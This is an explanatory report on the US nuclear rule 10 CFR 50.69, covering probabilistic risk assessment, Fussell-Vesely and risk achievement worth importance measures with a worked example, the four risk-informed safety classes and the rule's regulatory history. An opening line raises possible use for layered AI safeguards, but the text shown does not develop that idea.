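# Importance-based safety classification of nuclear plant components under 10 CFR 50.69, and whether it could work for AI safeguards

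## Reactor risk assessment and the two importance measures

10 CFR 50.69 is a US federal regulation that lets the owner of a nuclear power plant match the care given to each piece of equipment to its effect on accident risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted it in November 2004 as a voluntary alternative to the older rules. An owner who adopts it uses a numerical model of the plant's accident risk to sort structures, systems and components (SSCs) into four classes, and may then relax many of the quality requirements on equipment of low significance. AI developers have a similar problem because they layer several safeguards, such as refusal training, misuse classifiers and network isolation, and have to decide how much assurance each one needs. Whether the nuclear method could help them depends first on how its risk estimates are produced.

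### The safety-related label and special treatment

American reactor rules developed around a fixed list of accidents. Regulators assume that an event such as a broken coolant pipe or a strong earthquake happens, and require the plant to withstand it even if a piece of its safety equipment also fails. Engineers call this approach deterministic and the listed events design basis events. Nobody has to calculate how often each event would occur, though regulators used some judgement about likelihood when they made the list. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the notice that introduced 50.69, gives the example of a ruptured reactor vessel, which regulators left out as too improbable.

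The list determines which equipment gets the label "safety-related". Under the current text in eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions*, the government's online edition of the code, an SSC is safety-related if the plant relies on it during or after a design basis event for any of these purposes:

- keeping intact the vessel, pipes, pumps and valves that hold the reactor's cooling water under pressure;
- shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down;
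- preventing or limiting accidents that could expose people offsite to radiation doses comparable to the regulatory guideline.

A component needs to serve only one of these purposes to be safety-related, although for some years the regulations were worded as if it had to serve all of them. The original definition, in the earthquake rules, had an "or" between the purposes. A 1983 rule on electrical equipment changed the word to "and", apparently by mistake, and later rules copied it. The NRC restored the "or" in *Definition of Safety-Related Structures, Systems, and Components* (1997), noting that with an "and", none of the electrical equipment on its own list of typical safety-related items would have qualified.

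The safety-related label matters in practice because it brings what the NRC calls special treatment, meaning requirements beyond normal industrial practice. An ordinary industrial buyer of a pump specifies the flow and pressure, relies on the manufacturer's usual quality controls, and repairs the pump when it wears. If the same pump is safety-related, the plant owner must also have evidence that it would run under accident conditions, perhaps in a room full of steam or during an earthquake. The owner must control and document changes to the pump, use qualified people, arrange independent oversight of their work, test the pump under a prescribed programme, and report certain failures. Much of the extra cost is therefore for evidence about the pump rather than for a different pump. The NRC explains in the 2004 notice that regulators often imposed such requirements because more direct checks,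 such as a test under real accident conditions, could not show that the equipment would work.

Plants apply only some of the special treatment requirements to a smaller group of equipment that the industry calls "important to safety". For the most part, though, components are classified as either safety-related or not, and this label doesn't indicate how much a component contributes to safety.

### How a risk assessment works

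Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts from different questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The NRC sponsored the first broad application to commercial reactors, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which covered one plant of each main American type. According to the NRC's *Introduction to Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a training manual, the study was among the more controversial documents in the history of reactor safety. Three years later, a review committee found flaws in it but still judged the methods the best available. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the main investigations urged the NRC to use PRA much more widely. In 1988 the agency asked the owners of every licensed plant to search for its weak points, and most did so by building a PRA.

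Results from those models did not always match the old label. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, reports in its *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005) that some equipment central to the design accidents turned out to matter little to safety, while some equipment outside those accidents turned out to matter a good deal. Labelled equipment can be unimportant because the event it guards against is very rare at that site, or because other equipment can do the same job. NEI gives the example of a barrier against objects thrown by a tornado, whose importance depends on how often tornadoes strike the plant and on what stands behind the barrier.

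The opposite error arises because the design list deals poorly with several things failing at once. In a station blackout, the plant loses its grid connection and its own emergency generators together. The NRC manual lists blackout among the main contributors to core damage in boiling-water reactors, which make steam directly in the reactor vessel. Yet the regulations treat coping with a blackout as separate from the design basis accidents, so a standby power source that an owner installs for a blackout need not be safety-related.

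To build a PRA, analysts first list initiating events, the disturbances that force the plant's protective systems to act. Some start in the plant's own systems, such as a coolant leak or a loss of feedwater, and others start outside them, such as earthquakes and floods. The analysts estimate how many times a year each kind of event occurs, then trace which systems have to work afterwards and which combinations of failures lead to damage.

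The NRC manual explains the method with the example of an instructor who has to reach a classroom in the morning. Sunrise is the initiating event. The instructor needs an alarm clock or a wake-up call, then a car, then the elevator or the stairs. The instructor misses class if the alarm clock and the wake-up call both fail, if the car fails, or if the elevator and the stairs both fail. Each of these three is a minimal cut set, a combination of events that is just enough to cause the bad outcome. If the car and the alarm clock both failed, the instructor would also miss class, but that combination is not minimal because the car's failure alone is enough.

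In a reactor PRA, the bad outcome is usually core damage, in which the core loses its covering of water and heats up until the fuel is severely damaged. Adding up the frequencies of all the cut sets gives the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of such accidents per reactor-year. Analysts then trace the radioactive material through the containment, the heavy structure around the reactor, to estimate the large early release frequency (LERF), which is the yearly frequency of large releases that happen before people nearby can take protective action.

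A plant can do well on one figure and worse on the other. According to the manual, boiling-water reactors had a lower CDF than pressurized-water reactors, the other main American type, because they had more redundant systems. But their containments were more likely to fail early once the core was damaged.

Multiplying probabilities works only when the failures are independent, and often they are not. Two identical pumps may have the same manufacturing defect, sit in the same room when it floods, or be serviced by a technician who makes the same mistake on both. The NRC's 2013 glossary of risk terms defines common-cause failure as the failure of two or more SSCs from a single shared cause, and distinguishes it from common-mode failure, in which they also fail in the same manner. Analysts model common-cause failure as a separate event with its own probability.

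### An invented plant

A small made-up plant shows the arithmetic. Only three initiating events can threaten it.

Event I happens 0.1 times a year. Either pump A or pump B can deal with it, and each fails with probability 0.02. A common cause disables both with probability 0.001. If the plant loses both pumps, the operators have a backup procedure, which fails with probability 0.01. Event J happens 0.001 times a year and leads to core damage if valve V fails, which has probability 0.001. Event K happens 0.01 times a year and leads to core damage only if valve S fails (probability 0.001) and its backup fails (probability 0.0001).

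| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Frequency per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event I, pump A, pump B, operator backup | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Event I, common cause, operator backup | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Event J, valve V | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Event K, valve S, backup to S | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.0001 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total CDF | | 2.401 × 10⁻⁶ |

(Simple addition double-counts the cases in which two cut sets occur together. At probabilities this small the error does not matter.)

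The common cause contributes two and a half times as much as the separate failures of the two pumps. Leaving it out would give a CDF of 1.401 × 10⁻⁶, an error of more than 40 percent.

The total is one core damage accident in about 416,000 reactor-years. When NEI wrote its guideline, it counted some 2,700 reactor-years of American operation and 10,000 worldwide, too few to confirm the total by counting accidents. Its credibility depends on the failure data for individual parts, which are far more plentiful, and on whether the analysts thought of every important way the plant could fail.

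### Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth

CDF describes the whole plant, but to sort equipment an owner needs a number for each component. The industry's procedure uses two numbers per component and compares them with fixed cut-off values.

Fussell-Vesely importance (F-V) is the share of total risk that comes from cut sets containing a given failure:

F-V(x) = frequency of the cut sets that contain x ÷ total CDF

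Pump A's own failure appears in one cut set, so its F-V is 4 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 2.401 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.167. If pump A could never fail on its own, the plant's CDF would fall by 16.7 percent. Valve S's failure also appears in one cut set, and its F-V is 1 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 2.401 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.0004.

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which risk rises if the component is certain to fail:

RAW(x) = CDF with the failure probability of x set to 1 ÷ total CDF

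If pump A is certain to fail, event I leads to damage when the operators fail and either pump B fails or the common-cause failure occurs. Event I then contributes 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.001) × 0.01 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Events J and K still contribute 1.001 × 10⁻⁶, so the new total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing this by the original CDF gives a RAW of 9.2. If valve S is certain to fail instead, event K contributes 1 × 10⁻⁶ rather than 1 × 10⁻⁹, which raises the total to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ and gives a RAW of 1.4.

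| Item | Failure probability | F-V | RAW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pump A (own failure) | 0.02 | 0.167 | 9.2 |
| Common cause, pumps A and B | 0.001 | 0.416 | 417 |
| Operator backup | 0.01 | 0.583 | 59 |
| Valve V | 0.001 | 0.416 | 417 |
| Valve S | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 1.4 |
| Backup to S | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 5.2 |

The figure for pump A leaves out the common-cause event. The industry procedure adds that event to the component's F-V, which brings pump A to 0.583.

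F-V is the measure to use when a change might make a component somewhat more or less reliable. If an owner relaxes the maintenance of pump A and its own failure probability doubles to 0.04, CDF rises by F-V times its old value, from 2.401 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.801 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the failure probability of valve S raises CDF by only 0.04 percent.

RAW applies when the component is completely unavailable, for instance because a crew has taken it apart. While pump A is out of service, the plant's risk is 9.2 times its usual level. A week without the pump adds about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ to the probability of core damage, roughly as much as two months of normal operation.

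*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), written for the NRC, distinguished a feature's value in reducing risk further from its value in keeping risk at its current level. It recommended RAW for deciding where reliability assurance and maintenance matter most. For choosing improvements, it proposed risk reduction worth, the factor by which risk falls if a component becomes perfectly reliable. This equals 1 ÷ (1 − F-V), so it carries the same information as F-V. For pump A, it is 1.2.

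The two measures are linked through the component's failure probability p. CDF can be written as a × p + b, where a × p collects the cut sets that contain the component and b collects the rest. F-V is then a × p ÷ (a × p + b), RAW is (a + b) ÷ (a × p + b), and a line of algebra gives

RAW = 1 + F-V × (1 − p) ÷ p

For a given F-V, a more reliable component has a higher RAW. Valve S and its backup have the same F-V because they appear in the same cut set, but the backup is ten times as reliable, so losing it would increase the plant's risk more.

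Relying on F-V alone is risky under a rule that relaxes quality requirements. Suppose valve V failed once in 100,000 demands instead of once in 1,000. Its F-V would drop from 0.416 to 0.007, making it look unimportant, while its RAW would rise from 417 to about 710. The low F-V would reflect the valve's excellent record, which may be partly due to special treatment. An owner who looked only at F-V could relax the treatment that helped keep it low.

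Analysts calculate both measures for LERF as well as for CDF, and components can rank differently for LERF. Suppose that in the invented plant every core damage accident from event J bypasses the containment and causes a large early release, while only one in a hundred of the others does. LERF is then 1.014 × 10⁻⁶ a year, almost all of it from event J. Valve V's F-V rises to 0.986 and pump A's falls to 0.004.

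The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts that reviews the NRC's technical work, described the main weaknesses of these measures in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). One is that analysts usually calculate the measures for one component at a time, whereas a decision about quality requirements affects many components at once. As an extreme example, valve S in the invented plant has a RAW of 1.4 and its backup has a RAW of 5.2, but if both were certain to fail, every occurrence of event K would damage the core and CDF would rise by a factor of about 4,200.

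The committee's other concern was the PRA itself, because missing or poor analysis of fires, shutdown periods or human error distorts every importance figure. Each component's figures are divided by the same total CDF. If the analysts of the invented plant had overlooked event J, pump A's F-V would be 0.286 instead of 0.167, with no change in the pump. Overstating a hazard lowers the figures for components unrelated to it. Adding a flood scenario unrelated to the pumps, with a pessimistic frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, would reduce pump A's F-V to 0.015 and its RAW from 9.2 to 1.7. NEI calls this masking, and has analysts recalculate the measures without the flood when a pessimistic flood estimate dominates the total.

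## What the rule requires of each class of equipment

Section 50.69 keeps the safety-related label and adds a second test, which is whether a structure, system or component (SSC) performs a safety-significant function. The rule defines this as a function whose loss or degradation could seriously reduce safety margin or defense in depth, or seriously increase risk. Defense in depth is the use of several independent barriers so that no single failure leads to disaster. Together, the label and the test sort SSCs into four Risk-Informed Safety Classes (RISC).

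| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Safety-significant** | RISC-1: all existing requirements stay, and the owner must also support the performance assumed in the risk assessment | RISC-2: existing requirements stay, with the same added duty |
| **Low safety significance** | RISC-3: a list of special treatment requirements falls away, and a few general duties replace it | RISC-4: the same list falls away wherever it applied, and nothing replaces it |

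RISC-2 covers equipment that matters to risk but is not safety-related. When the NRC proposed the rule in 2003, it expected station blackout equipment, which need not be safety-related, generally to fall in this class. Valve S in the invented plant, if it is safety-related, is a candidate for RISC-3 because both its importance figures are low.

An owner who wants to use the rule applies for a license amendment, and the NRC reviews the classification method and the results of an outside peer review of the plant's PRA. The approval covers the method, so the owner can then classify one system after another without further NRC approval. A panel of plant experts, the Integrated Decision-Making Panel, makes the final classification. The owner must classify a whole system or structure at a time, because the NRC wanted analysts to identify all of its safety functions before judging any one part.

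### Requirements lifted from RISC-3 and RISC-4 equipment

Once an owner has sorted a system and documented the basis, eleven listed provisions no longer apply to its RISC-3 and RISC-4 equipment.

| Item in the rule | What the provision demands |
| --- | --- |
| (i) Part 21 and (iv) § 50.55(e) | Plant owners, holders of construction permits and their suppliers must promptly report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard |
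| (ii) Part of § 50.46a(b) | Nuclear quality assurance for the vents of the reactor coolant system |
| (iii) § 50.49 | A programme of tests and records showing that electrical equipment would work in accident conditions |
| (v) Parts of § 50.55a | In-service testing, in-service inspection, and repair and replacement rules from the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), plus quality and qualification clauses from electrical standards |
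| (vi) § 50.65, except paragraph (a)(4) | Monitoring of maintenance against set goals |
| (vii) § 50.72 and (viii) § 50.73 | Reports to the NRC about plant events |
| (ix) Appendix B to Part 50 | A detailed quality assurance programme for design, construction and operation |
| (x) Parts of Appendix J to Part 50 | Leak tests on certain openings and valves in the containment |
| (xi) Parts of Appendix A to Part 100 | Qualification tests or specified analyses showing that equipment can withstand the design earthquakes |

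As of 8 July 2026, the electronic Code of Federal Regulations lists only nine of the eleven items, omitting (i) and (iv). The text that the NRC published in 2004 has both, and the online source note cites no amendment after November 2004, so the omission looks like a copying error.

The NRC justified the list by arguing that a plant can tolerate some increase in the chance that an individual low-significance item fails, so owners don't need the same high assurance that it will work. The rule mostly removes requirements to prove that equipment will work. For example, a RISC-3 motor in a room that would fill with steam during an accident must still be able to run in steam, but the NRC no longer requires a qualification test to demonstrate it.

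For the leak tests, the agency backed its decision with numbers. Pipes and cables pass through the containment wall at openings called penetrations, and isolation valves close off the pipes in an accident. The rule exempts a low-significance penetration if it is one inch or less in size or if the owner keeps it continuously pressurized. It exempts a low-significance isolation valve that meets any of these conditions:

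- the valve has to be open during an accident to prevent or limit core damage;
- it is normally closed and sits in a closed, water-filled system;
- it sits in a closed system that is built for a higher pressure than the containment and has no connection to the reactor coolant boundary;
- it is one inch or less in size.

Most of the calculated risk from reactor accidents comes from those in which the containment breaks open or radioactive material bypasses it, so ordinary leakage adds little. A 1995 NRC study found that leakage usually had to reach about 100 times the permitted rate before risk rose significantly. In 1994 the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, calculated that testing isolation valves every ten years instead of every two would raise risk by less than 0.1 percent at a pressurized-water reactor with a large containment.

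Ten years is still much shorter than the life of a plant, and 50.69 ends these tests permanently. The NRC argued that the study's pessimistic assumptions compensated for this difference. For instance, the analysts counted a penetration as leaking when only one of its two valves leaked, and they included every valve then subject to testing, even those that the rule still requires owners to test. The NRC based this argument on judgement rather than calculation, but the factor of 100 leaves a lot of room for error. The argument also assumes that the valves close when they should, which these leak tests do not check. The agency expected owners to place most isolation valves in RISC-3, so that assumption depends on the general duties for that class. Tests of the whole containment and of the air lock door seals continue.

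The case for ending defect reports is weaker. Under Part 21, a supplier that finds a dangerous defect must tell its customers and the NRC, so that a fault found at one plant can lead to checks at others. The NRC reasoned that the failure of one correctly classified RISC-3 item changes risk only slightly, and that the remaining requirements would prevent simultaneous failures across several systems. It also thought a report from one plant would mean little elsewhere, because owners would now maintain this equipment differently. That last argument applies to wear and poor maintenance, but a manufacturing defect is already present on delivery.

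In practice, suppliers would still report some defects in RISC-3 equipment, because a supplier that sold a valve as safety-related has no way of knowing that the owner later moved it to RISC-3. The NRC considered requiring owners to tell suppliers about such changes but decided against it, partly because it saw some value in receiving the reports.

The agency also left several requirements in place. Owners must still assess and manage the added risk before they take equipment out of service for maintenance. ASME rules on repair and replacement still apply to Class 1 components, which include the main cooling water boundary, even when the panel places them in RISC-3. Class 2 and 3 components must still meet the rules on fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking at small flaws) because an earthquake could break several brittle parts at once.

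The general design criteria stayed in force because they govern what the plant must be able to do. The operating limits in the plant's technical specifications were already under separate revision, and fire protection had its own risk-based rule. The NRC kept the ageing programmes that owners need for license renewal because it did not want to disrupt a working review process.

### Duties that remain for RISC-3 equipment

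The owner must ensure, "with reasonable confidence", that RISC-3 equipment can still perform its safety-related functions under design basis conditions, including earthquakes and harsh environments, throughout its service life. The NRC described reasonable confidence as somewhat less than special treatment provides. It set no number for it. The owner needs enough data or other information to make a technical judgement, and must also meet these duties:

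- **Consistency.** The owner's treatment of the equipment must support the assumptions used to sort it.
- **Inspection and testing.** The owner must periodically inspect and test the equipment to determine that it will still work under design basis conditions.
- **Corrective action.** The owner must promptly correct any condition that would prevent the equipment from working. If the condition is significant, the owner must also find the cause and prevent a repeat.
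- **Feedback.** The owner must check whether the equipment's failure rates are approaching those assumed in the risk evaluation, and if they are, change either the treatment or the classification.

At least once every two refueling outages, the owner must also review changes to the plant and its operation, as well as operating experience from the plant and the rest of the industry, and update the PRA and the sorting where necessary.

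If valve S is in RISC-3 and wears out, its owner can buy a replacement without the nuclear quality assurance programme or a formal seismic test. The owner still needs a technical reason to believe that the new valve would work after the design earthquake, and has to test it from time to time. Choosing a valve with a lower capacity would be a design change, and 50.69 does not relax the ordinary rules on design changes.

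The other limit on relaxation applies to the plant as a whole. The rule requires reasonable confidence that any increase in CDF and LERF is small, and the notice defines small with figures from existing NRC guidance. If a plant's total CDF is 10⁻⁴ a year or less, the increase can be up to 10⁻⁵. If the total is higher, the increase can be up to 10⁻⁶. For LERF, the dividing line and both allowances are ten times lower. The allowance covers all the equipment that an owner sorts under the rule, even if the work takes years.

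Because the allowance is a fixed amount, it can be large relative to a plant's existing CDF. The invented plant has a CDF of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, and an increase of 10⁻⁵ would make it more than five times as large. The NRC would still call the increase small because the new total would be well below 10⁻⁴.

The NRC kept these duties because RISC-3 items collectively carry out functions that the plant needs in a design basis accident, even though each item contributes little to risk. The ACRS had made a similar point in 2000 when it warned that analysts calculate importance for one component at a time.

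### Duties for RISC-1 and RISC-2 equipment

RISC-1 equipment keeps every special treatment requirement. The rule also adds requirements for accidents beyond the design basis, which the old requirements did not cover. For example, a PRA may take credit for a pump that keeps running in a room hotter than its designers assumed. An owner who uses that PRA to sort equipment must have a technical basis for the pump's assumed reliability in the heat. An owner without one must develop it, perhaps through new tests, or lower the credit in the model.

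The low rating of other equipment often depends on this credit. If the hot-room pump is less reliable than the model assumes, its backups are more important than calculated, and the owner may have relaxed their treatment by mistake. The duty therefore also covers equipment in systems the owner has chosen not to sort, if the PRA relies on it.

RISC-2 equipment keeps its existing requirements, which may be few because owners usually buy and maintain it as ordinary industrial equipment. The rule also requires the owner to keep the equipment's treatment consistent with the PRA's assumptions, monitor its performance, and make adjustments when it falls short. The owner must report to the NRC any event that prevented, or would have prevented, a RISC-1 or RISC-2 item from performing a safety-significant function.

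Industry commenters feared that the rule would extend Appendix B to equipment that had never been subject to it. The NRC replied that it only wanted a valid basis for the reliability that owners had already claimed in their models, and that a properly documented PRA should contain that basis.

The agency also decided that defects in RISC-2 equipment need no report under Part 21, despite the equipment's significance. It argued that this equipment either starts disturbances or backs up RISC-1 equipment. It said the disturbances lead to an accident only if several other things also fail. Years of plant risk studies had found improvements worth making but nothing that needed immediate action. RISC-2 items also differ from plant to plant, so a defect notice would help few other owners.

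### From staff paper to final rule

In 1997, before the rule existed, the NRC let the South Texas Project relax quality assurance for safety-related equipment of low significance. The savings were disappointing because replacement parts still had to meet the environmental, seismic and ASME requirements. The plant then asked for exemptions from many more rules, and the NRC granted them in 2001. The NRC considers the 1997 attempt a principal reason for writing the rule.

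In December 1998 the NRC staff sent the Commission, the appointed members who head the agency, a paper with options for basing reactor rules on risk. Option 2 would change which equipment needs special treatment without changing the design basis accidents. Option 3 covered changes to those accidents and to the technical requirements. The Commission approved work on Option 2 in June 1999, and an early notice in March 2000 drew more than 200 comments.

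The ACRS reviewed the draft rule in September 2002. John Larkins, its executive director, told the staff that the committee agreed to publishing the rule for comment and would continue to meet with them. His memo, *Proposed Rulemaking on 10 CFR 50.69* (Larkins, 2002), contains no reasons for the decision and no position on how owners should treat RISC-3 equipment. The NRC published the proposal in May 2003 and received 26 sets of comments. The staff sent the Commission a draft final rule in June 2004, and the Commission approved it with changes in October. The NRC published the final rule on 22 November, and it took effect a month later.

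Most of the definitions, the sorting requirements and the duties for RISC-1 and RISC-2 barely changed between the two versions. The RISC-3 requirements did.

| Subject | 2003 proposal | 2004 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic duty | Run processes that give reasonable confidence in the equipment | Ensure, with reasonable confidence, that the equipment can work |
| Design conditions | Names them: temperature, pressure, humidity, chemicals, radiation, submergence, ageing, earthquake loads | Refers generally to seismic and environmental conditions and effects |
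| Procurement | Purchased items must satisfy their design requirements | No separate requirement |
| Maintenance and testing | Periodic maintenance, inspection, testing and surveillance against prescribed acceptance criteria | Periodic inspection and testing |
| Corrective action | Identify, document and correct conditions that "could" prevent the equipment from working | Correct conditions that "would" prevent it; for significant ones, find the cause and prevent a repeat |
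| Link to sorting | Not explicit in the RISC-3 duties | Treatment must be consistent with the sorting |
| Fracture toughness | No exception in the rule text, though the notice said the design requirements would still apply | Rule text expressly keeps the requirements |
| Periodic review | At least every 36 months | At least every two refueling outages |

In the final rule, the Commission removed most of the proposal's instructions on how to treat the equipment and strengthened the requirements on results. The final rule also requires owners to look for the cause of a serious fault in RISC-3 equipment, which the proposal did not. Plants that refuel every two years get an extra year between reviews, while the interval for plants that refuel every 18 months stays the same.

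### The dispute over RISC-3 treatment

Industry commenters mostly thought the 2003 wording was too prescriptive for equipment of low significance, while state agencies and public interest groups thought it was too weak. These agencies and groups recalled the industry's earlier trouble with substandard parts and wanted detailed requirements against common-cause failure and gradual degradation. They also wanted the NRC to approve each owner's treatment programme in advance, since the equipment was still safety-related.

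The Commission gave the industry the flexible wording it had asked for. The Commission argued that careful sorting, proof that the risk increase is small, operating feedback and the general duties together gave enough protection. It declined to review treatment programmes in advance and planned instead to inspect a sample of plants, focusing mostly on RISC-1 and RISC-2.

The NRC had good reason to hesitate over this, because the comments showed that some companies read the proposal much more loosely than the agency had intended. Some in the industry thought that exercising a pump or valve, meaning running or moving it, was enough to show that it would work in an accident. The NRC answered that operating experience had shown otherwise. It had already found that timing the stroke of a motor-operated valve, a somewhat more informative check than exercising it, did not establish that the valve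 would work under accident conditions. ASME had likewise added pump tests at substantial flow because the earlier tests put too little load on the pump.

Another commenter claimed that RISC-3 electrical equipment would raise no concerns about ageing. The agency replied that owners must consider how long the equipment will last and how heat, radiation and wear act together on its materials.

These answers appear in the explanatory notice, but the regulation became less specific on the same points. The proposed rule named ageing as a condition that RISC-3 equipment must withstand, while the final rule refers only to environmental "effects". An owner or inspector who reads only the regulation would have to work out that exercising a valve isn't enough.

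The added clause on consistency is the Commission's main safeguard here. A risk sensitivity study recalculates risk with the failure probabilities of all low-significance equipment raised together. One company had argued that an owner who performs this study need not consider how reduced treatment affects reliability. Under the clause, the owner must keep the equipment reliable enough for the study to remain valid.

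Neither side had good data on how much less reliable a component becomes without special treatment. Some commenters wanted owners to put an upper bound on the loss of reliability. Others said that commercial and safety-related equipment failed at similar rates, but the study they cited had not gone through formal NRC review, and the Commission refused to rely on it. The Commission conceded that it was hard to predict how a particular change in treatment would affect reliability, so the rule relies heavily on feedback after the change.

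Feedback has a weakness too, because a standby valve may never face its design earthquake and most of the data on it will come from the owner's own tests. If those tests are too easy, the data will look good even if the valve would fail. Owners also lose some outside information. Commenters told the NRC that existing programmes already let plants share experience, but the agency pointed out that 50.69 would end some of those programmes for RISC-3 equipment.

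The industry's own comments supported the critics on common-cause failure. One company observed that PRAs rarely model common causes that cut across systems, and another that they typically ignore degradation caused by a change in treatment. The agency recognized that a large rise in common-cause failures would invalidate the calculation that the risk increase is small, so an application must take such failures into account. The Commission adopted wording for the duty to find the cause of significant faults that was close to a proposal from NEI, which modelled it on Appendix B.

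NEI argued that the NRC could approve the use of 50.69 less formally than by license amendment, because the rule merely gave owners another way to comply with existing rules. The Commission required license amendments because the rule lets owners depart from requirements that would otherwise apply to the plant. It added that reviewers would have to use substantial engineering judgement, since the rule contains no objective criteria for an adequate PRA.

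### Who may use the rule

The rule is available only for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, because the Commission thought it lacked the experience to write risk-based requirements for other designs. Holders of operating licenses and renewed licenses can use the rule, as can applicants for construction permits, operating licenses, design approvals, manufacturing licenses and combined licenses (which cover both construction and operation).

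A company can ask to use 50.69 when it applies for a combined license, but the list omits companies that already hold one, so the text doesn't provide for a later request. The final rule also excludes applicants for certification of a standard reactor design, whom the 2003 proposal would have admitted. The industry has petitioned the NRC to change who may use the rule, but the NRC text of July 2026 still doesn't list holders of combined licenses.

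### The July 2026 proposal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now rewriting much of its rulebook under an executive order President Trump signed in May 2025. Its proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, issued on 1 July 2026, would add an Appendix T to Part 50 as a voluntary alternative to the quality assurance criteria in Appendix B. Applicants who meet certain conditions could adjust quality assurance to each item's contribution to safety and risk. The NRC would also stop overseeing suppliers where it judged this appropriate.

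Appendix T would be more gradual than 50.69, which keeps Appendix B in full for RISC-1 equipment and drops it for RISC-3. It would also cover less, because it deals only with quality assurance. At the South Texas plant in the 1990s, relaxing quality assurance alone saved little while the other requirements stayed in force. Other parts of the package address those requirements. For example, owners could ask for alternatives to any provision in the codes and standards rule, and could propose risk-informed acceptance criteria in place of prescriptive ones. The agency estimates that the whole package would save the industry and the agency a net $1.86 billion before discounting.

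The proposal's executive summary announces no change to 50.69, and the rule is not among the sections that the agency lists for adjustment to Appendix T. The package could still affect it indirectly:

- Item (ix) lifts only Appendix B. Unless the NRC edits that item, an owner who adopts Appendix T would get no relief from the new criteria through 50.69.
- Item (xi) refers to seismic requirements in Appendix A to Part 100, which the NRC proposes to delete.
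- The agency would define "design basis event" in § 50.2 and, in draft guidance, set thresholds for deciding which events qualify. Because the safety-related label depends on those events, a shorter list could move equipment from RISC-1 to RISC-2, or from RISC-3 to RISC-4, with no change in the equipment or its risk.

The last of these would matter most for an owner, since RISC-4 equipment has none of the general duties that apply to RISC-3.

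The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency has finished smaller rules under the same order. One lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule*), and another, published on 3 November 2026, sets new procedures for contested hearings (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*). As of late November, the July proposal was apparently still pending.

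## How a plant sorts its equipment

Section 50.69 lists the requirements a sorting method must meet but gives no thresholds or step-by-step procedure. Owners take both from NEI 00-04, a guideline NEI published in July 2005. The NRC accepted the guideline, with conditions, in Regulatory Guide 1.201, whose current revision dates from May 2006. An owner may propose a different method, but NEI warns that the NRC will examine it more closely.

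The procedure treats every safety-related item as RISC-1 until the owner has a reason to move it to RISC-3. Analysts calculate the importance of each item and check what else would protect the plant if the item failed. They also recalculate the plant's risk assuming that all low-significance equipment has become less reliable. The expert panel then reviews the results.

The low-pressure core spray system of a boiling-water reactor is a convenient example for these steps. Its pumps spray water onto the core once reactor pressure has dropped.

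### Drawing the system and listing its functions

The owner first gathers the plant's design documents, maintenance records and risk analyses. The rule requires a PRA that covers accidents starting inside the plant (internal events) while the reactor runs at full power. NEI requires this model to match the plant as built and as operated. If the peer reviewers found a significant problem, the owner has to correct the model, calculate how much the problem could affect the sorting, or justify the original choice.

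Analysts then decide where the system begins and ends. For core spray, the boundary would include the pumps, valves and pipes, and perhaps the breakers that connect the pump motors to their power supply. It would probably leave out the electrical bus that feeds the breakers, because the bus also feeds other systems.

Some parts serve two systems, wherever analysts draw the boundary between them. NEI gives the example of a ventilation cooler with cooling-water pipes attached. A plant may count those pipes as ventilation equipment, but their failure could also affect the cooling-water system. If the pipes look unimportant for ventilation, the owner leaves them unsorted and keeps their existing treatment until it has also sorted the cooling-water system.

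Next, the analysts list everything the system does, using the design basis, the PRA, the maintenance programme and normal operations. Core spray delivers water to the core, but its pipes also hold water under pressure, and some of its valves can close off openings in the containment. Every tagged component must belong to at least one function, and the analysts create a new function for any component that doesn't fit. They may also split a function, for example by giving the small valves that crews use to fill and drain the pipes their own function, so that these valves don't automatically get the same rating as the pumps.

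### The importance thresholds

If a system plays no part in preventing or limiting severe accidents, its functions are provisionally low and go straight to the defense in depth check. Core spray does play a part, so the analysts calculate F-V and RAW for its components, once for core damage and once for large early releases. A component is provisionally significant if it exceeds any one of these values:

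- an F-V of 0.005, summed over all its failure modes and the common-cause events that include it;
- a RAW of 2, taking the highest figure among its own failure modes;
- a RAW of 20 for any common-cause event that includes it.

A component is significant if it is involved in more than half a percent of the plant's risk, or if the risk would more than double without it. NEI based the cut-offs on values already accepted in similar applications. It set a higher RAW cut-off for common-cause events because they disable two or more trains (complete sets of equipment that can each do the job) at once. Owners can use risk reduction worth instead of F-V, with a cut-off of about 1.005.

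NEI illustrates the thresholds with valve A, one of three valves that a common cause could disable together.

| Failure mode | F-V | RAW | Common-cause RAW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valve A fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 | |
| Valve A fails to remain closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 | |
| Valve A is closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 | |
| A, B and C all fail to open from a common cause | 0.004 | | 54 |
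| A and B fail to open from a common cause | 0.0007 | | 5.6 |
| A and C fail to open from a common cause | 0.0006 | | 4.9 |
| **Figure for valve A** | **0.01082** (sum) | **1.7** (highest) | **54** (highest) |
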